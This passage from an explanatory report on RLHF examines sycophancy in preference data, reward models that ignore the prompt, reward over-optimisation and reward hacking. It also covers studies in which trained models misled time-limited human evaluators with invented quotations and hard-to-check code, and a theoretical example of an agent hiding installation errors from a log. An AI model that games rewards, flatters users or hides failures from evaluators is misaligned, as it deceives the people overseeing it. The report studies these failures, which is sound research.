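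The comparison can't isolate the effect of the protocol, because the datasets also contain different claims, users and models. Community Alignment's margin was also low among its English examples (+0.7%), so language doesn't seem to explain it. Among its annotators in the United States, the margin was +10.1% for invalid factual claims but −14.2% for contested claims about the user's character or abilities, with each figure based on fewer than 400 pairs. A cleaner test would give the same prompts and answers to people working under each set of instructions.

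The margin also varied with how open the user seemed to disagreement. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4% when the user seemed open to it. For invalid claims from users who seemed open, it was −3.5%, so these voters chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

### Why a small margin can still matter

On the study's stricter measure, the preferred answer was more likely than its rival to contain inappropriate agreement by only 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences are small partly because they are averaged over all pairs, including those in which both answers, or neither, had the fault. Such pairs make up at least 80% of each dataset and don't show how raters treat the fault.

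Among the remaining pairs in HH-RLHF, the answer with inappropriate agreement won 58% of the time (8.8 wins for every 6.4 losses). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that feature alone would score that answer higher by ln(8.8/6.4), or 0.32. The last column below shows the effect of such a lead on a policy that starts with 20% inappropriate agreement, at optimisation strength β = 5.

| Dataset | Reported gap | Win rate when only one answer had the fault | Inappropriate agreement after training |
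|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +2.3 points | 58% | 55% |
| Chatbot Arena | +2.0 points | 55% | 42% |
| Community Alignment | +0.1 points | 50% | 21% |

The table illustrates how a gap of two points in the data could become a large change in behaviour, but it is not a forecast. It assumes that the reward model learns exactly this lead and that the two kinds of answer do not otherwise differ. By the covariance theorem, the effect depends on how agreement covaries with the total reward, so differences in clarity or accuracy could cancel a lead of 0.32.

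Preference data can also train a reward model to favor sycophancy when most raters are right. If users are usually correct and raters sensibly prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will learn to score agreement highly, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend rebalancing the data to include enough cases where correcting the user is the better answer.

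The Meta study therefore weakens the claim that annotators generally like flattery. Particular groups of raters may still favour unwarranted agreement on particular topics, or a reward model may extend a reasonable preference too far.

### Judges with rubrics, and assistants with profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran two further studies on sources of agreement other than human raters, one of them on AI judges. For that study, they started with 3,602 values that AI systems express in conversation and chose 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

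For each value they also wrote an opposite rubric, then trained separate copies of Llama 3.2, a small 3-billion-parameter model, to score well on each rubric. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that the judge scores above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, models trained to pursue the values showed inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of tests, against 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped.

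The rubrics added only two points compared with the neutral judge, even though the researchers had searched for values that would cause trouble. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. The experiment supports a mechanism in which a well-meant word such as "supportive" becomes an instruction to agree and training amplifies it. It can't show how common this is in commercial training.

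The other study involved no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a false, distorted, contested or unverifiable claim. In some conditions, a paragraph describing the user preceded the message, as it might in an assistant with memory. A description that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

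A description of somebody else had little effect on agreement, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced it. Personal conversation raised agreement by about two points, even when it came from a different invented user. The matching description had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. The model seems to respond to recent, relevant information about the person.

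This was the largest average effect in the three studies, although their scales aren't directly comparable. The invented users were more consistent and easier to read than real ones, so the researchers expect a smaller effect in practice. The effect matters for interpreting ratings because two copies of the same model, trained on the same preferences, can differ in sycophancy depending on what a product puts in front of the question.

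### Reward models that barely use the question

A reward model can favour agreement only if its score depends on what the user said. Overriding can come from the opposite fault, a score that depends on the answer but hardly at all on the request.

Suppose that in 90% of training comparisons the user doesn't specify a length and raters pick the detailed answer, while in the other 10% the user asks for one sentence and raters pick the short one. A reward model whose scores don't depend on the question fits these choices best by scoring detailed answers ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than short ones. It predicts 90% of the choices correctly, which would be a high accuracy on a test set, but it is wrong every time the user asks for one sentence. If the base policy obeys that request 90% of the time, training on this reward at β = 1 reduces the rate to 50%, and at β = 2 to 10%.

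A reward model that used the question would fit the data even better than one that ignored it, so training need not produce a model that ignores the question. But only a minority of comparisons train the model to use the question, because in the rest it doesn't change which answer is better. Ordinary preference data also rarely include the same answer under two different questions, which would make the question's effect obvious.

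In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested for neglect of the question by deleting it from the input to reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. A model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem for Qwen and 8 for Llama.

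| Solver and reward model | One solution, no selection | Question shown | Question deleted | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, 1.5B reward model | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B, 7B reward model | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, 8B reward model scoring the outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, 8B reward model scoring the steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

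Deleting the question lowered the Qwen solver's score by at most 0.4 points, while the weaker Llama solver kept about 70% or more of the benefit of selection. Removing the later steps of the solution lowered Qwen's score more, which supports the researchers' view that these reward models mainly measure whether a solution is coherent.

The reward models did use the question when they had one. When Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong questions (last column), selection stopped helping the Llama solver, and changing the numbers in a question also altered the scores sharply. A written solution usually restates the problem's key numbers, so a reader could often judge it without seeing the question too. These models were also trained to predict correctness, not human preference, so the result doesn't transfer directly to reward models for chatbots.

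In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested general-purpose reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by scoring each answer under its own prompt and under four unrelated prompts drawn at random. The six main models ranked the correct prompt first 88 to 99% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from a model that ignored the prompt. For five of the six, the wrong prompts lowered the score by 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations. Most current reward models of this kind give clearly lower scores to answers unrelated to the prompt.

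The reward model for Tulu 3, an open chatbot, was much less sensitive, dropping only 1.1 standard deviations. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how closely the scores followed people's helpfulness ratings. With the right prompts, an answer that people rated one standard deviation higher scored 0.40 standard deviations higher with the Tulu model. With unrelated prompts, the increase was still 0.31, over three quarters as large. For one of the Skywork reward models, a widely used open family, it fell from 0.47 to 0.02. On an older set of ratings, the Tulu model's figure fell further, from 0.39 to 0.15.

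An unrelated prompt is an easy test, however, because a response can ignore an instruction and still be on topic, as when a chatbot writes five paragraphs after a request for one sentence. When the researchers substituted a prompt that asked only part of the original question, the penalty shrank to between 0.7 and 1.3 standard deviations. A smaller penalty makes sense because the answer is still partly suitable, but it also lets another feature outweigh the mismatch more easily. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on requests for a particular style, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. Three Skywork reward models, which did well or might be expected to do well on unrelated prompts, averaged only about 65–70%.

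The kind of feedback may affect how much a reward model uses the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the same pairs of answers, using either people's graded ratings or only which answer won. Wrong prompts lowered scores by about 2.8 standard deviations in the models trained on ratings and about 2.0 in those trained on comparisons. When the researchers reduced the ratings to 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, the drop shrank to about the same level as for the comparisons. This suggests that the detail in the ratings made the models use the prompt more, though the models trained on comparisons used different training settings.

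Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so they do not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. This matters when developers use a reward model to filter a dataset, for example by keeping the top 30% of answers across all prompts. In *Poolwise*, however, the score differences between prompts were useful, and removing them lowered the helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

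A reward model that is sensitive to the prompt can help a chatbot follow an unusual request, but it can also reward the chatbot for fitting its answer to who the user seems to be. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical answers after changing only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. Answers scored slightly higher with the version of the prompt that a model had written them for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The reward model was one of those that *Poolwise* found highly sensitive to wrong prompts.

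### What stored comparisons cannot establish

A positive margin for agreeable answers doesn't prove that raters chose them because of the agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models. If the more capable model also happens to be more agreeable, users who care only about quality will still produce a positive margin. A regression can adjust only for labeled features, and only as well as the labels capture them.

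The answers in a dataset are also a sample of what some earlier models wrote. Training may produce answers that are much more persuasive than any of these, and the raters' choices don't show how they would have judged such answers. Sharma and colleagues tried to anticipate such answers in their tests of misconceptions by selecting the agreeing replies from thousands of drafts.

Even a complete account of the data wouldn't show what a model learns from it. Preference training made OLMo 3, the open model described in the previous section, give way more often, although the training pairs mostly favoured correction. Sharma and colleagues got different results from best-of-N and reinforcement learning with the same reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that they audited human preferences without training a model on them. To find out whether the +23.4% in Chatbot Arena makes chatbots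 worse at moral advice, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with those comparisons and one without, and test both on users who are in the wrong.

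## Experiments on over-optimising a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human raters to measure the effect of over-optimising a reward model. They fitted the reward model to raters' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used PPO to train several policies against it, each with a different KL penalty. Raters compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who posted. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored higher were the ones raters liked less.

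The most heavily optimised policy had moved about 250 nats from its starting point. When a 28-year-old wrote that he wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries still roughly matched the posts, but those about a broken fridge and a saved password used the same template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something, often ending with a plea such as "pls halp".

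The final policies moved only 14 to 18 nats. Raters preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. These ratings are fairly good evidence of quality, because a rater who has read the post can check whether a summary is faithful to it.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring the rise and fall precisely takes far more ratings than researchers can usually afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, was the one Ouyang and colleagues had fitted to their contractors' choices. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised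 a policy against each proxy. They could then score each policy's answers with the gold model at every stage of optimisation.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

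The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The coefficient $b$ is unrelated to the optimisation strength β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

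Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-N. The KL divergence of best-of-N is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which gives these gold scores:

| Draws (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, which is 2 here, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Reaching the peak takes 148 draws per question. Four draws achieve 64% of the possible gain, and continuing past the peak to 1,000 draws loses only 5% of it. Losing the whole gain would take 24 million draws per question, so in this example cost would stop a developer long before then.

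Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each step starts from the policy produced by the last. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, its curve peaks at $d = 2.7$, or 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at 55 nats. The policy that wrote about the gymnast had moved more than four times that many nats.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. But at equal proxy scores, the two methods gave more similar gold scores. Stiennon and colleagues had already found this with human raters. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

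If the proxy's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score would keep rising, so such errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from moderately long answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

### Size, data and when to stop

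Larger proxies led to higher peaks and slower declines. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as many new comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

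The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given distance, but not the gold score. In this experiment, the penalty worked only like early stopping, which ends training before quality declines. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the theory, since a penalty on distance contains no information about quality.

Early stopping requires a measure of quality other than the proxy. A developer can collect new human ratings at intervals during training. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes a cheaper check. Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and tracked its scores from both. When the scores diverge, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the model it was optimised against. But if raters in both halves favoured flattery,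 both scores would rise as the policy became more flattering.

The best stopping point also varies between questions, so any single one is a compromise. Gao and colleagues used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was the correct one, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. For this riddle, stopping at 100 draws would have been worse than stopping at either 10 or 30,000.

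Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons as the policy changes. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, the formula predicts an extra gold score of $b\,d \ln k$, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

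### Whether the curves hold for newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could achieve. This score grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, even when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. On the smallest proxy, though, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

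Their theory suggests that the KL budget should grow with $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. The experiments used best-of-N and a calculated version of the ideal trained policy, so they didn't test how an algorithm such as PPO behaves in practice. No people rated the answers.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings, of summaries, translations and stories. They derived a formula for the gain in human ratings under gentle optimisation. In this report's notation it is $A d + B d^2$, the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve with $B$ in place of $-b$. $A$ depends on how well the proxy tracks human ratings overall, and $B$ mainly on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are. Two proxies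 that correlate equally well with human ratings can therefore have different curves. Using both terms predicted the gain on new items better than $A$ alone.

However, they tested the formula only up to 0.1 nats, and best-of-N with just two draws reaches 0.19. Human ratings therefore support the start of the curve but don't test its peak. In a small test with DPO, a reward model rather than people measured the gain, which was about half the predicted size.

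DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a similar decline at high KL divergence. Policy size may matter more with DPO. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under DPO and related methods.

When answers can be checked, researchers don't need a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, which would have given a developer little cause for alarm. Training software often reports KL divergence as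 an average per token, and if this figure is one, the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent rewarded separately for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained on reward models that score each step of a solution reached near-perfect scores, while their accuracy stagnated rather than fell. Newer systems thus still show a gap between proxy reward and true quality, but these results don't test Gao and colleagues' formulas. Developers can't assume that the old values of $a$ and $b$ still apply.

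### Penalising uncertain rewards

Another approach is to lower the reward wherever the reward model seems unsure. A developer can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward from the spread of scores $r$ for an answer. In this report's notation it is

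$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta r}\right]$$

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The plain average is 1.4. The cautious reward is 1.3 at β = 0.1, 0.43 at β = 1 and −0.68 at β = 5. The two low scores therefore count for more as optimisation gets stronger, and when β is very large, only the lowest score matters.

If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula simplifies to $\mu - \beta\sigma^2/2$. This version is common in practice, but it can give too low a value when the scores aren't bell-shaped. In the example at β = 5, it gives −2.2, lower than any of the ten models' scores.

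The penalty helps only if disagreement between the reward models tracks actual error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the two were only weakly related, probably because all the reward models started from the same language model. If ten models all give high scores to confident nonsense, they will agree about it, and the penalty will be close to zero.

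### Changes between checkpoints

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared four ways of training small policies, about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2: PPO with various KL penalties, PPO with no KL penalty ("aggressive" PPO), DPO, and PPO with an uncertainty penalty. The last method estimated uncertainty by scoring each answer four times with random parts of the reward model switched off, then subtracted a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the reward.

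Two outside judges, one a Claude model and the other an OpenAI model, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana then compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), and classified each change by the direction in which the reward and Claude's rating moved. There were 1,920 such changes:

| Pattern | Reward | Claude's rating | Number | Share |
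|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | up | up | 100 | 5.2% |
| Reward hacking | up | down | 127 | 6.6% |
| Optimisation collapse | down | down | 99 | 5.2% |
| Proxy under-alignment | down | up | 122 | 6.4% |
| Conservative stagnation | unchanged | unchanged | 748 | 39.0% |
| Mixed | only one of the two changed | | 724 | 37.7% |

In one case of reward hacking, an answer about tax software switched from recommending TurboTax to recommending the invented products "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose, while Claude's rating of the answer fell from 6 to 2 and the OpenAI model's fell from 7 to 4. But in 99 of the 226 cases where Claude's rating fell and the reward changed, the reward fell too, so a developer could have noticed the decline from the reward alone.

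The counts are weak evidence that the policies were exploiting the reward model. If the reward and Claude's rating had moved independently, about 115 changes would have fallen in the reward-hacking row, and 127 did. Each judge also rated each answer only once, so some of the movement is probably noise.

Aggressive PPO had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 14.5%. The uncertainty penalty reduced this to 11.3% with a small weight and 10.9% with a larger one, but the confidence intervals for both reductions include zero. DPO and the reference models, which had only learned to imitate example answers, had no reward hacking, mostly because their scores hardly changed.

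Abahana's sixth pattern, "evaluator gaming", can overlap with the others. It occurs when the two judges' ratings move in opposite directions, which happened in 75 of the 1,920 changes (3.9%). After one change in an answer to a request for a private address, Claude's rating fell from 5.5 to 2 while the OpenAI model's rose from 1 to 3. When Abahana averaged the ratings over all prompts at each checkpoint, the judges disagreed in 14 of 31 changes (45%), but only one disagreement remained after Abahana ignored changes of 0.1 points or less.

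In three of the 12 training settings, some individual prompts showed reward hacking that the checkpoint averages did not. The study used only 64 prompts and no human ratings, so it is better evidence that individual prompts should be checked than of how often each failure occurs in larger models.

### What the gold score leaves out

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. The gold model learned from contractors' choices, so it inherits their mistakes and adds some of its own. If the contractors favoured answers that agreed with them, a policy could raise its gold score by becoming more sycophantic, and the experiment would count this as an improvement.

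The real peak could therefore come earlier than the measured one. In the best-of-N example, the gold score peaks at 148 draws. If the gold model misses some of the damage, and usefulness instead follows $d(1 - 0.4d)$, then usefulness peaks at about 12 draws. Between 12 and 148 draws, the gold score rises from 0.86 to 1.00 while usefulness falls from 0.63 to 0.40, so a developer who stopped at the gold peak would have lost over a third of the peak usefulness.

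An AI judge that is given only the answer has the same limitation. It can flag "LyftTax" as an implausible product, but it can't check whether someone who followed a more plausible recommendation filed a correct tax return. A second judge given the same text can't either.

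## Experiments on misleading human evaluators

A person who has three minutes to judge an answer about a long article can check only part of it. Training on such judgements therefore rewards answers that look right after three minutes, even if they are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a common form of RLHF makes a model better at passing quick human checks without making it better at the task. They found a large effect, but other researchers then found serious problems in the training code, especially in the reading experiments.

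### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems from the APPS benchmark.

Both tasks have gold labels, which the researchers treat as the truth. In the reading task, groups of three to five people had decided the correct answers with no time limit. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for its problem. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the result, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

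Wen and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters with PPO, using three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from users' choices in Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise.

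The programming reward approximated how people evaluate programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

The researchers then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it.

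### More approval without more correct answers

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
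| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In programming, evaluators' approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount. Since correctness stayed nearly constant, almost all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. With the task-specific reward model, errors rose much more than approvals, so evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers, and they ended up less accurate than random guessing.

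Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. People also kept trying, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

The evaluators' comments help explain their mistakes. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model invented a quotation full of economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other.

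Training changed the model's programs in a similar way. Evaluators often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of those. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

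As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on the gold labels. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the rewards caused the problem, rather than PPO itself. It doesn't show whether the rewards were flawed in the same way as those in ordinary training.

### What the reading models couldn't see

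In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work. After PPO, their copies of the reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published model from before PPO already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

They traced this to the training code, which cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. The model's memory limit required some shortening, but it allowed 4,096 tokens. They then gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it was not in about 86–88% of examples. It chose the right answer from the full passage 92–95% of the time, so it was a reasonable, though imperfect, judge.

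Suppose the model can only guess on 87% of questions and answers the other 13% perfectly. Its accuracy is then 43.5% + 13%, or 56.5%. The actual model's accuracy was about 52% before training and about 50% after. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn to be correct, which makes it much less surprising that training didn't improve correctness in the reading task.

The reward models had even less information. During PPO, both received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. The task-specific one had also been trained on examples without passages. Neither could distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so a convincing fabrication could score as high as genuine evidence. The human evaluators in the final study, whom the reward models stood in for, did have the passage and could at least partly check quotations against it.

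The original paper lists the reward models' inputs in an appendix, and the passage isn't among them. However, the paper doesn't mention the shortening or discuss what the missing passage implies. It presents the training as standard practice and contrasts it with earlier experiments that deliberately induced misleading behaviour.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which cut off roughly 30–35% of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But most problem descriptions were complete, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the programming result.

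### The rerun with full passages

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also asked the model to reason before answering, and wrote prompts stating that a checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified.

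When they reproduced the original set-up, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. In the new set-up, both rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. The model also stopped favouring one letter.

Some of that gain may have come from learning the format. The training curves start at 36% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and the model sometimes ran out of space before it gave an answer. But learning to finish an answer can't by itself raise accuracy much above 50%, so most of the gain beyond that probably reflects better reading.

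To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but restored the short passages and the blind reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full passages were necessary for the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the information was still missing. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The new model or prompts must also have mattered, but the team didn't test these separately.

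The middle result is also compatible with the original claim. Reward hacking requires accuracy to fall, but a model can mislead evaluators without becoming less accurate. If its accuracy stays at chance while it argues more persuasively, it will win more approval for wrong answers, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. Testing whether this happened would require people to judge the outputs, and the rerun included no human study.

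Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it never saw the passages either, but they didn't retrain with it. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time. They have strong evidence that the reading experiment was unrealistic, but weaker evidence about what a realistic version would do to human evaluators.

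### The original team's response

The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. A reward model without the article was meant to imitate real evaluators, who often can't check a long article in the time they have. The researchers also cited earlier experiments in which human judges assessed arguments about passages they couldn't read in full. On the shortening, they replied that popular training software commonly does this and that many companies can't afford long texts, though the largest laboratories may be able to.

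They also maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended. Nobody instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about what counts as intended.

This is a fair answer to any suggestion that the researchers trained the model to deceive, but it is less convincing as a defence of the set-up's realism. An evaluator with three minutes can still look up a suspicious quotation, and the judges in the earlier experiments had help such as a tool that verified quotations. The reward model couldn't look up quotations and had no such help. The need to imitate hurried evaluators also doesn't explain why the model being trained should lose most of the passage, which a developer who wanted a useful reading assistant would try to avoid.

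### Why unseen failures are worth hiding

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory behind the experiment, and that theory doesn't depend on the experiment's code. The paper analyses RLHF when evaluators see only part of what happened. They have to guess the rest and rate the result based on that guess, so training favours whatever looks best under the guess.

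In their main example, an agent installs two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only the log. Installing the first, a graphics driver, is worth 1 point. The second adds 10 if it installs successfully and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that keeps errors out of the log, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 more point. The possible totals are therefore 11 for full success, 1 for stopping after the driver, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one.

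A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. Suppose an evaluator who sees that log thinks the two explanations equally likely. They value it at the average of −5 and 1, which is −2. If the second installation works half the time, the agent's choices compare as follows:

| After installing the driver | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
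| Try the second installation and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the second installation and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best choice, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator, so training on the evaluator's comparisons selects hiding. Half of the attempts succeed, and these look the same either way. In the other half, the evaluator values what they see at −2 if the errors are hidden, but at −4 if the failure is obvious. Training stops favoring hiding only when the evaluator is more than 5/6 (83%) sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

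A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the likely failure averages −2.5, so the evaluator prefers it. Training therefore favours an attempt that is not worth making, because the log shows that the agent hid nothing.

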